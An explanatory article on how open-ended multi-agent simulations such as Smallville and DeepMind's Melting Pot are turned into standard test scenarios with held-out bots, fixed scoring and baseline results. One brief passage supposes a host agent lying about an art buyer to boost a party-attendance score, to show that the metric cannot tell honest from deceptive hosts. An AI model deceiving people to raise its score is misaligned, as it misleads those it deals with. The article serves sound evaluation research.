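# Turning open-ended agent worlds into standard test scenarios

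## What is fixed when an open-ended agent world becomes a test

An open-ended agent world is a simulation in which several agents act over a long time with no fixed task, script or end state. An agent is a program that acts, observes what its action did, and adjusts its next action. Social scientists have built such worlds for decades, at first with agents that followed a few hand-written rules. Many newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so their agents gossip and bargain in ordinary sentences. AI researchers also want to use these worlds to find out how a particular agent behaves among others, such as whether it cooperates or how it copes with strangers. A test of this needs conditions that someone else can set up again and a result that can be used to compare two agents. An open-ended world has neither until a designer decides which parts of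 it to keep fixed.

### The party in Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a widely copied small-town world. Its game map had a café, a bar, a park, shops and houses, and its 25 agents ran on the version of ChatGPT then available. Each agent started with a paragraph describing its job, family and acquaintances. The software logged everything the agent perceived. Whenever the agent had to act, the software scored the logged memories for recency, importance and relevance to the moment, and passed the top ones to the language model. Two or three times a simulated day, the model also condensed recent memories into broader conclusions, such as that a student named Klaus cares a great deal about his research, and the software added these to the log.

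Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe, where she works, from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. They gave another, Maria, a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited the friends and customers she met, and Maria helped her decorate and asked Klaus to come. By the end, twelve agents besides Isabella had heard about the party, and five of them came. The researchers interviewed the other seven. Three cited conflicts (Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show), and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. Park and colleagues use verbs like "invite" as shorthand and do not claim that the programs have human-like agency.

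### Why the party is a poor measurement

Suppose someone reruns the town with a newer model and eight guests come. This wouldn't be enough to show that the newer model is the better host, for several reasons.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that no protocol governs each meeting between agents in an open-ended world, so a small variation in one agent can change the course of the whole simulation. Park and colleagues wanted to compare their full agent design with versions that lacked some kinds of memory, but realised that a fresh run for each version would end up in a different state. They therefore had every version answer interview questions from the memories of a single run, which probably understated the differences between them.

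In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a goal-free world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. The agents could accumulate quite different histories in each run, yet 32 of 37 world-level measures stayed stable, including the rate at which pairs of agents settled into lasting contact. Some of the same pairs also formed repeatedly, more often than chance or individual sociability would explain, though the researchers could establish this only for their main combination of model and personas. At least within one configuration, then, events vary between runs much more than the statistics do. Smallville would plausibly produce a similar density of acquaintance each time, but there is much less reason to expect the same five guests.

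The twelve invited agents at Park and colleagues' party count as one observation, not twelve. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) took eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing, let them discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and then gave them a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers had drifted further than those of copies with the same briefings and no conversation. The extra drift was small, about 0.18 points per trait on the questionnaire's rating scale, and agents that only wrote to themselves for as long showed a good part of it, so it is unclear how much of it came from the interaction itself. Regardless of that share, agents in one run have a common history and influence each other, so the run is the unit of observation.

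A second difficulty is that nobody set a goal to score. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that open-ended work studies the pattern of interaction itself and has no task on which to grade anyone. Isabella had an intention, but no one had decided how many guests would count as success, and Rajiv did nothing wrong by staying with his paintings. The guests are also a confounder. Park and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to be helpful had made their agents overly cooperative, so a full café might reflect obliging guests more than a skilful host.

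The last problem is working out where the behaviour comes from. Van Duijn and colleagues find emergence hard to distinguish from retrieval: when LLM agents converge on a norm, it may have arisen from their interaction or come from the model's training data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to an experiment in which randomly paired LLM agents each picked a word, earned points when the words matched, and eventually all settled on a common word. Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the word. Many, though fewer, also predicted that all the agents would converge.

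The experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models they questioned took the game to have two players. The "best move" would also backfire in a population, because different pairs would settle on different words. They also pointed to results that recitation explains badly: small committed minorities could overturn an established word, and some populations of one Llama model switched from their shared word to another with no outside push. The reply seems right that no model was reciting *which* word would win. It is less convincing against the suspicion that the readiness to converge is itself learned. That suspicion is stronger for a Valentine's party than for an arbitrary word, since the training data presumably contain many such parties. A fixed test cannot settle where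 a skill came from, but it can measure whether the agent gets people to come, which is more tractable.

### Freezing the party

Park and colleagues built no such test, but their town supplies most of the parts for one.

The designer first chooses the *setting*: the place, the time, the rules and the actions open to the agents. For example, a test might start at 2 pm on 14 February in Hobbs Cafe and stop at 5:15 pm. Agents can talk, leave and come back, but the test leaves out the rest of the town.

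The designer next fixes the *co-players*, meaning any agents that the tested agent meets. The tested agent takes Isabella's place, and the designer puts four others in the café: Maria, Klaus, Rajiv with his show to prepare, and Tom, who in the original run remembered wanting to discuss the local election at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Each of the four starts every run with the same description and the same memories. This is technically feasible, since Alisch and colleagues routinely froze and copied their agents' complete state, including persona, memory and conversation history. Their results also show that fixing only the description would leave much of a co-player's behaviour free to vary. When they gave agents the memories of a strongly authoritarian character without changing the persona, the agents' measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards that character.

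The *goals* are also fixed. The tested agent is instructed to get at least three of the four to be in the café at 5 pm. The co-players need goals too, and Rajiv's is to finish his paintings.

Finally, the designer fixes the *scoring*, which includes the rule that turns a run into a score and the number of runs. Here a program checks who is in the café at 5:15 and awards 1 for three or more guests and 0 otherwise. Twenty runs give a success rate *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20). An agent that succeeds in ten of the twenty has a rate of 50% and a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval is roughly 28% to 72%. Twenty runs are enough to distinguish a very good host from a very poor one, but too few to reliably detect smaller differences. With the same success rate, a hundred runs would narrow the interval to about 40% to 60%.

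Two research groups could now run the same test and argue about the result, but the score would leave out behavior that matters. Maria's invitation to Klaus, arguably the best moment of the original, counts under this rule only if it raises attendance. A host who lures Rajiv by making up an art buyer scores as well as an honest one.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

To say that the co-players are fixed is still ambiguous, and designers mean at least three different things by it.

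In the strictest sense, a fixed test uses the same words every time. Park and colleagues asked each of their 25 agents "Did you know there is a Valentine's Day party?" and compared the answers. This can work for a questionnaire, but mostly not for a conversation. If Rajiv gave the same refusal whatever he heard, he would go on refusing even after the host had offered to hang his paintings in the café, and no agent could show any skill at persuading him.

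More often, designers fix a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does given what it has observed. Rajiv then runs on the same model with the same memories in every test, and his reply depends on how the host approaches him. His exact words may still vary, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The model must stay the same, which takes some care with commercial models. Zheng and colleagues disclose that in one of their side comparisons, the runs with and without conversation used different DeepSeek model identifiers, and that they had no record of the exact versions.

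In the loosest sense, the designer fixes only the distribution from which cases are drawn. For example, the designer might list twenty townspeople and draw four at random as guests for each run. The guests can differ between runs, but anyone with the list and the drawing rule can produce more runs of the same kind. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) applies this idea to a whole world, running a simulated technology forum 30 times with identical parameters but a different random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices) each time. Drawing new guests for each run helps keep the test from favoring an agent that happens to suit Maria and Tom, but it also adds variation between runs, so the designer needs more runs.

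One test can combine these meanings of "fixed". In Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent tests, each co-player is a policy that no longer learns, and the software draws the co-players for each episode from a fixed population.

### The parts of a scenario, and why they include strangers

Melting Pot also supplies much of the vocabulary. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting without its inhabitants the *substrate*. In the frozen party, this is the café, the clock and the list of possible actions. The agent under test is the *focal agent*, or the *focal population* if there are several. The co-players that the designer supplies and holds fixed form the *background population*, and their performance does not count toward the main score. A *scenario*, the unit of testing, combines a substrate with a background population and a rule for who fills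 which place. Most Melting Pot scenarios are *mixed-motive*, which means the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The party is mildly mixed-motive because Rajiv might enjoy it, but every hour he spends there is an hour he can't spend painting.

The background population in Melting Pot is also *held-out*, meaning it is hidden from developers and their agents until the final test. Developers may train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but not with these co-players. This is because agents that train together overfit to one another, picking up habits that work only with their usual partners.

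*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens with a game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without conferring. If they choose the same lever they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that learn by *self-play*, playing with copies of themselves or with agents trained alongside them, settle on one of the nine by chance and collect the full point every time. In *cross-play*, where separately trained agents are paired, each pulls the lever it learned to choose. Two strangers who choose at random among the nine get an average of 1/9, or about 0.11 points. Self-play never finds the 0.9 lever, although it is the sensible choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can single out.

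Researchers measure the damage by training several sets of agents separately and pairing them in every combination. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) defines the gap between self-play and cross-play as agents' average score with their own training partners minus their average score with partners from other sets. The gap can be large even in simple games. On one small laser-tag map in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent's expected reward was 34.2% lower when its partner came from a separate but identical training run.

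The same experiments found no such loss in two other games, though, presumably because these required no coordination. In the cooperative cooking game that *OvercookedV2* (2025) re-examines, self-play agents played well with strangers in two kitchen layouts but showed a significant performance gap in all the others. The size of the loss seems to depend on how often the setting forces players to agree on an arbitrary choice.

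Familiar partners can inflate a score even when the task involves no arbitrary choices. An agent that had rehearsed the party a thousand times with the same Maria might find a sentence that always gets her to come, and its success rate would rise although it had become no better at inviting people.

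## Melting Pot: building test scenarios from simulated worlds and trained bots

Testing agents on strangers requires a supply of strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, produced them with the same technique that produces the agents under test. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. The DeepMind team trained groups of co-players, froze them, and put them into small computer games together with the agents to be scored. One line sums up the construction:

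substrate + background population = scenario

The main reason for building tests this way is to save labour. Leibo and colleagues compare writing one new test environment to designing a computer game, which is far more work than labelling another image for an image-recognition test. Worlds with several agents provide new problems with less work, because each agent is part of the others' surroundings.

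In Clean Up, one of the suite's games, seven players each earn a point for every apple they pick in an orchard. Apples grow only while someone keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning means leaving the orchard. If four players spend most of their time at the river, a newcomer does best by picking apples. If those four never clean the river, the newcomer should clean it, because otherwise the apples will soon run out. The best behaviour therefore depends on what the other players do, even when the map and rules stay the same.

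### The substrate as a game

Formally, a substrate is a partially observable general-sum Markov game for *N* players. Clean Up illustrates each requirement in this definition.

The *state* is everything that is true of the world at one step, including where the players stand, which apples are ripe and how polluted the river is. Every player picks an *action*, such as moving forward, turning or cleaning. A *transition function* takes the current state and all seven actions and gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions, not on earlier history. A *reward function* then gives each player a number. "General-sum" means that these numbers need not add up to zero. Unlike in chess, where one side's win is the other's loss, all seven players in Clean Up can score well or badly together.

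"Partially observable" means that no player sees the whole state. In most substrates, each player receives an image of 88 by 88 pixels, which covers 11 by 11 squares: nine rows ahead of the player, its own row, one row behind, and five columns on each side. So a player cleaning the river may not know how many others are eating. The agents also start without knowing the rules, and have to discover by trial that pollution stops the apples from growing.

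An agent's policy gives a probability for each action and can depend on everything the agent has observed and done so far, even though the game's next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions. A player's *return* is the total reward it collects in an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the first version of Clean Up.

### Who sits where, and who counts

To turn a substrate into a scenario, the designer marks each player slot as focal or background. Leibo and colleagues, who call members of the background population bots, write this as a vector **c**, with *c*ᵢ = 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a bot. For a Clean Up scenario with four focal players and three bots, **c** = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

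The software then draws a policy for each place from the matching population. The main score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄ = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

Here *m* is the number of focal players, and E[*R*ᵢ] is player *i*'s return, averaged over the draw of players and chance events in the game. Multiplying by *c*ᵢ removes the bots from the sum.

Suppose the four focal players average 12, 8, 10 and 6 apples over many episodes, while three free-riding bots average 30, 28 and 32. The focal per-capita return is (12 + 8 + 10 + 6)/4 = 9. The average over all seven players would be 18, but the score excludes the bots' 90 apples. It also does not depend on how the focal players divided their 36 apples, so four returns of 9 would score the same as one of 36 and three of 0.

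Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on Commons Harvest: Closed, a game about defending rooms full of apples. Agents could take turns harvesting, which would be fairer than letting whoever holds a room keep the crop. But the team had never seen agents learn to do this, and the score would not have rewarded them for it. They do propose secondary measures, such as the bots' average return and how equally the bots' gains are spread. The bots' return matters for agents that might one day work among people, because it can reveal whether an agent prospers by making everybody else worse off.

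To the focal players, the bots are part of the world. Once the designer has fixed the bots' policies, one can treat their behaviour as part of the transition and reward functions, so a seven-player game with three bots becomes a four-player game. Each new background population therefore gives the focal players a new game on the same map.

The software picks each focal player independently, so developers cannot send in a team with fixed jobs. Suppose seven agents trained together in Clean Up and settled into two full-time cleaners and five full-time eaters. This works in training, where all seven are always present. But if a test draws four players from the seven, with repeats allowed, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues intended to penalise fixed roles in this way. Agents can still divide the labour, but they have to work out who does what during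 the episode, by watching the others.

### Residents, visitors and copies

The balance of ones and zeros determines a scenario's mode. Leibo and colleagues motivate the modes with the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

Resident mode, in which focal agents outnumber bots, mostly tests whether the cooperation a population has developed on its own can survive a few unfamiliar bots. Clean Up's scenario 1 is a harsh case, with four focal players and three bots that eat and never clean. The focal players have to do all the cleaning without letting the bots take all the apples. Agapiou and colleagues describe a good solution in which all four clean at once, so that apples grow too fast for the bots to finish them before the cleaners get back.

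In visitor mode the bots are the majority, and scenarios often test whether a newcomer can recognise the local convention and follow it without retraining. But in Clean Up's scenario 0, three focal players join four bots that clean persistently and rarely eat, and the focal players score highest by eating apples instead of cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues argue that this also maximises social welfare, since the bots leave the apples alone and more cleaning would be wasted effort. That is correct if welfare is measured in apples, but an agent that noticed its help wasn't needed gets the same score as one that exploits any generous partner, so other scenarios are needed to tell them apart.

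Some scenarios in the 2021 suite are neither resident nor visitor. In an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, four focal players meet four bots, a mix labeled "half-and-half" in the scenario list.

The 2021 protocol also has a *universalization* mode, which uses no bots. The software draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every place, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. With the two cleaners and five eaters from above, the draw produces seven cleaners two times in seven, and they keep the river clean but eat no apples. Otherwise it produces seven eaters, who leave the river filthy. Both groups score badly, although the original seven did well together. Because this mode needs no hidden co-players, developers could run it during training, so Leibo and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic rather than a proper test of generalisation.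 Agapiou and colleagues define only resident and visitor modes for version 2.0, and none of their nine Clean Up scenarios is a universalization test.

### What developers may train on

The protocol lets developers train agents in the substrate without limit and alter the substrate during training, for instance by showing each agent the rewards and observations of its co-players. The test scenarios do not provide such extras, so the trained agents must act without them. Leibo and colleagues left the training method open so that the same tests could compare very different approaches.

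The agents don't train with the bots, and the test is *zero-shot*, meaning that the agents' policies no longer change once it begins. An agent whose policy has memory can still adapt within an episode, for example by adjusting after a co-player has cleaned twice, but it can't carry what it learned into the next episode.

The suite is open-source, so the bots are hidden from the agents by a rule that researchers agree to follow. Developers also know roughly what their agents will face, because the 2021 and 2022 papers both describe in plain English how the bots in each scenario behave. Someone who reads that Clean Up contains bots that alternate between cleaning and eating could train similar bots as practice partners for their agents. The protocol allows this because it rules out only training with the test bots themselves, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that the agents can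 cope with unfamiliar behaviour. The organisers of a 2023 contest on the suite made the test stricter by scoring entries on scenarios that the entrants had not seen.

The first version of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players had the same kinds of observations and actions. Version 2.0 gives each player slot in a substrate a *role*, which determines what the player can see and do and can also give the player a preference. For example, one game about coordinating on a choice of composer has a "Bach fan" role and a "Stravinsky fan" role.

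Agapiou and colleagues replace the single fixed substrate with a *substrate factory*, a function *F*(**r**) that takes a list of roles **r** and returns a game with one place for each role. Developers can call the factory as often as they like and train agents for every role it supports. They submit a focal population that supplies policies for whichever role a place requires. The test scenario fixes the list of roles and fills some of the places with bots. During training, the agents neither encounter these bots nor know which list the test will use. An agent might play its own role well but still have learned to rely on the mix of roles it saw in training.

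### Making the bots

Scenarios are only as good as their bots, and Leibo and colleagues make the bots in three stages: specification, training and quality control.

The designer first decides how the bot should behave, such as "always cleans" or "plays rock", and then looks for a reward that would produce that behavior. Substrates emit *events*, which are signals that, for example, a player has eaten an apple or zapped another player. (Zapping means firing a beam, available in most substrates, that can freeze other players or remove them from the game for a while.) The designer can attach rewards to any of these events.

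The Capture the Flag bots, for example, earned 1 point during training for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag to base, 5 for picking up the other team's flag, and 25 for capturing it. They lost 25 points when the other team captured theirs. Focal agents have a much harder task because they learn only from pixels and the game's real rewards.

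Designers can also use penalties to get the behaviour they want. Agapiou and colleagues trained bots for Commons Harvest: Open, a game in which apples stop growing back once players have stripped a patch bare. They gave the bots the normal reward for apples and a negative reward for every use of the beam, which produced "pacifist" bots that overharvest but never attack. For the cooking games, they made a semi-skilled chef by saving the skilled chef's policy from an earlier point in its training.

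Some behaviours are hard to capture in a single reward, particularly those that depend on what others do. Leibo and colleagues build these from simpler parts and call the result a *puppet*. They train one neural network to pursue several goals, each tied to a type of event. During training, the network receives the current goal as an extra input and is rewarded for following it, and the goal switches at random intervals. After training, a short hand-written program chooses the goal, using rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour".

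The best-known puppet is a Clean Up bot that cleans only if others are cleaning. Its network can either clean or eat, and the rule picks between them. In the 2021 version, one such bot joins six focal players and cleans as long as at least one other player does, so it helps a focal group that does some cleaning but not one made up entirely of free riders. The rule uses events from the game itself, so a puppet can apparently respond to cleaning it can't see.

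A bot trained only with other bots of its own kind might behave oddly when it meets an unfamiliar focal agent, and the scenario would then no longer test what its designer intended. To guard against this, Leibo and colleagues include some co-players in the bots' training that are likely to resemble future focal agents. For the rock-paper-scissors game, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors alongside "free" bots that received the game's true rewards. They typically left the free bots out of the final scenarios.

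The team tests each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, usually some that trained with it and some that didn't. If the candidate was trained to bring about a certain event and doesn't, the team rejects it. This should catch bots that have learned nothing useful, but it is much less likely to catch occasional faults. A bot that misbehaves in one episode out of twenty has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through ten episodes without misbehaving, and about a 21% chance of getting through thirty. The test is also limited to co-players that already exist, and the agents that later face the bot may behave unlike any of them.

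Plain-English descriptions of the bots may also be inaccurate. In version 2.0, Clean Up's scenario 7 has two focal players and five "suspicious" bots, each of which cleans only if at least three others are cleaning. According to the description, the focal players need to clean just once at the start, "with at least three individuals", after which the bots will keep each other cleaning. But there are only two focal players, so either the description contains a mistake or the bots are less strict than it suggests. Only running the scenario would settle which.

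Descriptions also change between versions. In the 2021 version, one bot joined in cleaning when one other player cleaned, but in 2.0 it waits for two others. Bots that alternate between cleaning and eating switch every 200 steps in 2.0 instead of every 250. A result on "Clean Up scenario 4" is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

### Allelopathic Harvest, worked through

Allelopathic Harvest is a good game for seeing what the bots contribute, because its best outcome depends on which convention the group follows. The name comes from plants that suppress the growth of their neighbours. Sixteen players share a field of 29 by 30 squares, which starts with 348 unripe berry plants, 116 each of red, green and blue. Players can replant any unripe berry in another colour or eat a ripe one. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

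Each unripe berry has a probability *p* of ripening at each step, which depends on the number *b* of plants of its colour on the whole map:

*p* = 0.000005 × *b*

When 116 plants share a colour, each unripe berry of that colour has a 0.00058 probability of ripening per step, so the average wait is about 1,720 steps, most of a 2,000-step episode. If all 348 plants have the same colour, the probability is 0.00174 and the average wait falls to about 575 steps. The average number of berries that ripen per step across the field is each colour's probability times its number of unripe plants, added up over the colours. For the even split this is 3 × 116 × 0.00058, or about 0.20 berries per step. A single colour gives 348 × 0.00174, or about 0.61, which is three times as many.

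Everyone therefore benefits if the group settles on one colour, but players with different tastes prefer different colours. Replanting also takes time that a player could spend eating, so each player would prefer the others to do it.

In scenario 0 of version 2.0, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. Agapiou and colleagues chose these bots from a larger set of trained bots because they planted green more than the others did. The bots got no special reward for planting green. The focal players must decide whether to push for red or go along with green.

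A rough calculation is enough to answer this. Assume that players eat berries as soon as they ripen, that eaten berries become unripe again, that each of the sixteen players gets an equal share of every colour, and that replanting takes no time. A red-preferring visitor can then expect the following over 2,000 steps:

| Colours on the map | Berries ripening per step | Visitor's return |
|---|---|---|
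| Even split of three colours | 0.20 | 34 |
| One quarter red, three quarters green | 0.38 | 52 |
| All green | 0.61 | 76 |
| All red | 0.61 | 151 |

The visitor gets more than twice as much from an all-green field as from the even split, even though it never eats a red berry. All red would be better still, but four players can't impose it on twelve. At most, they could plausibly keep part of the field red. If they keep a quarter of it red (second row), they get about a third less than if they let it all turn green. More generally, if a fraction *x* of the plants is red and the rest green, the visitor's return is proportional to 2*x*² + (1 − *x*)², which is lower than the all-green value of 1 for any red share between zero and two thirds.

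The assumption of equal sharing favors this argument, since visitors who prefer red would look for red berries. But even if they ate every red berry on the quarter-red map, while getting the same total number of berries as everyone else, their return would rise only to about 66. Going along with green would still be better, with a return of 76.

An agent first has to notice the convention, but it sees at most 121 of the field's 870 squares at a time. A player's avatar takes on the colour it last planted, so a field full of green avatars suggests to a newcomer that the others usually plant green. Eating sometimes turns an avatar white, which makes it possible to spot players who harvest without planting.

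Scenario 1 has the same numbers and the same red-preferring visitors, but the twelve bots now plant red, so the visitors' taste matches the convention. An agent that always plants red should do well here and badly in scenario 0, so comparing the two helps to distinguish following a convention from merely having a taste that matches it. However, doing well in both scenarios doesn't show that an agent follows the convention. Under the assumptions above, an agent that only eats and never plants would also do well in both, because the bots do the planting.

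That kind of laziness does more harm in Scenario 2. Fourteen focal players, most preferring red and some preferring green, meet just two bots, which plant either red or green. If the focal players don't plant, the two bots have to convert the field by themselves, and the berries ripen slowly for much longer. The focal players need their own convention, and they have to defend it when the bots plant the wrong colour, which they can do by zapping. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. Persistence in planting red, which hurt the focal players when they were a minority, is now useful. No single rule, such as "plant your favourite" or "copy whoever is nearby", would be right in all three scenarios.

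The scenario numbers can also cause confusion. In 2021, the game's scenario 0 was a resident scenario with a single green-planting bot, and scenario 1 had four visitors joining a green-planting majority.

### What the frozen bots replace

The game predates the bots. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, used a larger version with 24 players and five berry colours to study how conventions form. By default, equal numbers of players preferred each of four colours. All 24 learned at the same time, each from its own experience and without a model of the game to plan with. They still established conventions and sometimes switched from one to another, and some agents ended up working against their own preference because coordinating was worth more.

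In Melting Pot scenarios like 0 and 1, the bots have already settled on green or red, and the test measures how well newcomers cope with that convention. Köster and colleagues most wanted to explain how a group without a convention develops one, but this now happens mainly during training, before scoring begins. It happens again in part in resident scenarios, where the focal players have to apply conventions from their training in a new group.

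The test scenarios keep much of the open-ended original. The bots react to what they observe, so a focal agent's behaviour affects theirs. A conditional cleaner, for example, cleans only if others in its group do. The players' returns still depend on one another's actions, and there are still conventions to recognise, follow or defend. In several games, the bots also stay hostile after being exploited. In one version of Chicken, a game in which mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both sides, six bots play peacefully until a partner takes advantage of one of them. That bot is then aggressive towards everyone it meets, so exploiting it early affects play for the rest of the episode.

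But the bots don't learn after training. The grudge and any forgiveness are fixed rules. A focal agent can trigger a response the bots already have, but it can't teach them a new one, and two groups can't gradually work out a compromise that neither had at the start. In Köster and colleagues' world, punishing an agent for planting blue could change what it did in later episodes. In Melting Pot, zapping a bot briefly removes it or triggers a reaction it learned in training, and the next episode begins with the same bot, unchanged.

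Language is missing as well. Leibo and colleagues name communication as the largest area of multi-agent research they left out, and saw no reason why later scenarios couldn't include it. The Concordia Contest later applied the same general protocol to agents that talk. Players also can't explicitly create new rules or institutions. An agent in Allelopathic Harvest has ten actions, all for moving, turning, planting and zapping, so it can't propose a vote on the berry colour or appoint someone to do the planting. Agapiou and colleagues like to think of training as a chance for agents to form their own "artificial civil society", with norms and institutions, but agents would have to build these from the game's existing moves, for example by making a habit of zapping whoever plants the wrong berry.

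The last loss follows from how designers make bots. They start with a behaviour they have already thought of, look for a reward that produces it, and discard candidates that do something else. Training may still produce surprising details, but designers would probably reject a bot that invented an interesting new way of living by the river. Focal agents are free to invent new behaviour, but the main score would reflect only how it affected their returns.

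*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine environments, mostly derived from Melting Pot, and gives each its own measure because returns alone don't fully capture behaviour. For Clean Up, the measure is the number of river squares that agents clean. This count would show whether a group's low return came from laziness or from cleaning too much.

The DeepMind team's answer to the limits of any single background population is to add more scenarios. The 2021 suite had 21 substrates (games for two to sixteen players) and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios (over 256, according to Google DeepMind's project page). The average rose from about four scenarios per substrate to about five, so the growth came mainly from new games and less from testing each game with more kinds of unfamiliar players. An agent's score on a given game still depends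 on a handful of social situations, such as nine in Clean Up and three in Allelopathic Harvest.

The computing power needed for training also limits who can use the suite. Guo and colleagues say that training in Melting Pot takes over 1,000 processors or a great deal of time. They report that rewriting the environments to run on a graphics card made training at least 50 times faster on a machine with a single card. Their comparison is with one particular set of Melting Pot training programs.

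Researchers have since used Melting Pot's simulated worlds and trained bots both together and separately. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) uses the full protocol in five tasks, including the held-out bots, so it tests how agents get on with bots they didn't train with. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) doesn't test this. It uses Clean Up and two other substrates but holds out personas, the character descriptions that its agents are meant to act on. Among other things, it measures whether an agent's path through the game can be matched to its persona.

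## What Melting Pot scores showed, and how contestants met them in 2023

DeepMind published baseline scores with both releases of Melting Pot. The scores showed that agents can do well among their training partners and badly among strangers, and a 2023 contest took its scoring scale from them. The algorithms behind the scores date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

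### Selfish and prosocial learners

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning algorithms. A3C was a standard method, V-MPO was a newer one that had done very well in single-player games, and OPRE was designed for games with several agents. They used each algorithm to train one group of agents on each of the 21 substrates. Each group had as many agents as the game has players, and every agent trained for a billion steps.

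They also trained *prosocial* variants, in which each agent learned from the group's average return instead of its own. (They left out the zero-sum games, where that average is always zero.) Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones, although one might expect them to do better in mixed-motive games.

Stag Hunt in the Matrix shows one reason. Eight players walk around collecting two resources, which stand for hunting stag and hunting hare. When one player hits another with a beam, the software pays both according to the mix of resources they carry. Suppose that two stag hunters get 4 points each, a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 2. If a fraction *s* of a player's resources is stag, and a fraction *q* of its partner's, the player gets

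4*sq* + 2(1 − *s*)

Collecting more stag raises this payoff only if *q* is above one half. In a group that shares its rewards, everyone soon collects stag, so *q* stays close to 1 and an agent has no reason to check what its partner is carrying. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but they scored close to random play in the test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. With the payoffs above, "exploit" is a little strong, since the hare hunter gets 2 points either way and the stag hunter gets nothing. The problem didn't show up in the training scores because no agent hunted hare in training.

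Clean Up had the opposite result, with only prosocial agents doing significantly better than random play. A selfish agent gets no reward for cleaning the river, but when agents share rewards, the cleaner also gets a reward for every apple collected. But sharing makes learning harder, because an idle agent gets the same reward as a busy one and has trouble working out which of its own actions helped.

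Leibo and colleagues also measured the background population's average return, leaving out zero-sum games and resident scenarios. The background bots generally earned more alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones, except in the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had failed to learn. The main score doesn't include this benefit to the bots.

The ranking of the algorithms changed between releases. In 2021, V-MPO ranked first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues found that A3C, by then renamed ACB, ranked first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Their main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, which keeps learning stable when rewards vary greatly in size. V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, while OPRE and A3C got it only in 2022. However, the team also added many scenarios, moved to different hardware and retuned the agents, so the comparison can't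 isolate PopArt's effect.

The Stag Hunt result also changed in 2022, when prosocial agents were among the best performers in that game and in Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier failure therefore shows what can happen to agents that have met only cooperators, not that sharing rewards generally makes agents easy to exploit. Agapiou and colleagues describe their numbers as a rough indication of what off-the-shelf methods achieve, not as a verdict on any algorithm.

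### What a score of 1 means

Raw returns are hard to compare across games, since 50 points might be excellent in one and poor in another. Both releases therefore use min-max normalisation:

score = (*R* − *R*_min) / (*R*_max − *R*_min)

Here *R* is the focal per-capita return, and *R*_min and *R*_max are the returns of the worst and best agents on that scenario. The designers expected the worst to be an agent that picks actions at random and the best to be an *exploiter*, a selfish agent that trains directly on the test scenario, including its bots, for up to a billion steps. If so, a score of 0.7 would mean that an agent's return was 70% of the way from the random agent's to the exploiter's.

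This often worked, but Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five were in a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, where they replaced the exploiter with a stronger one they had trained. The other eleven were scenario 1 of Clean Up, scenario 2 of four of the cooking games, three King of the Hill scenarios, and one scenario each from Commons Harvest: Closed, Predator Prey: Random Forest and Territory: Inside Out.

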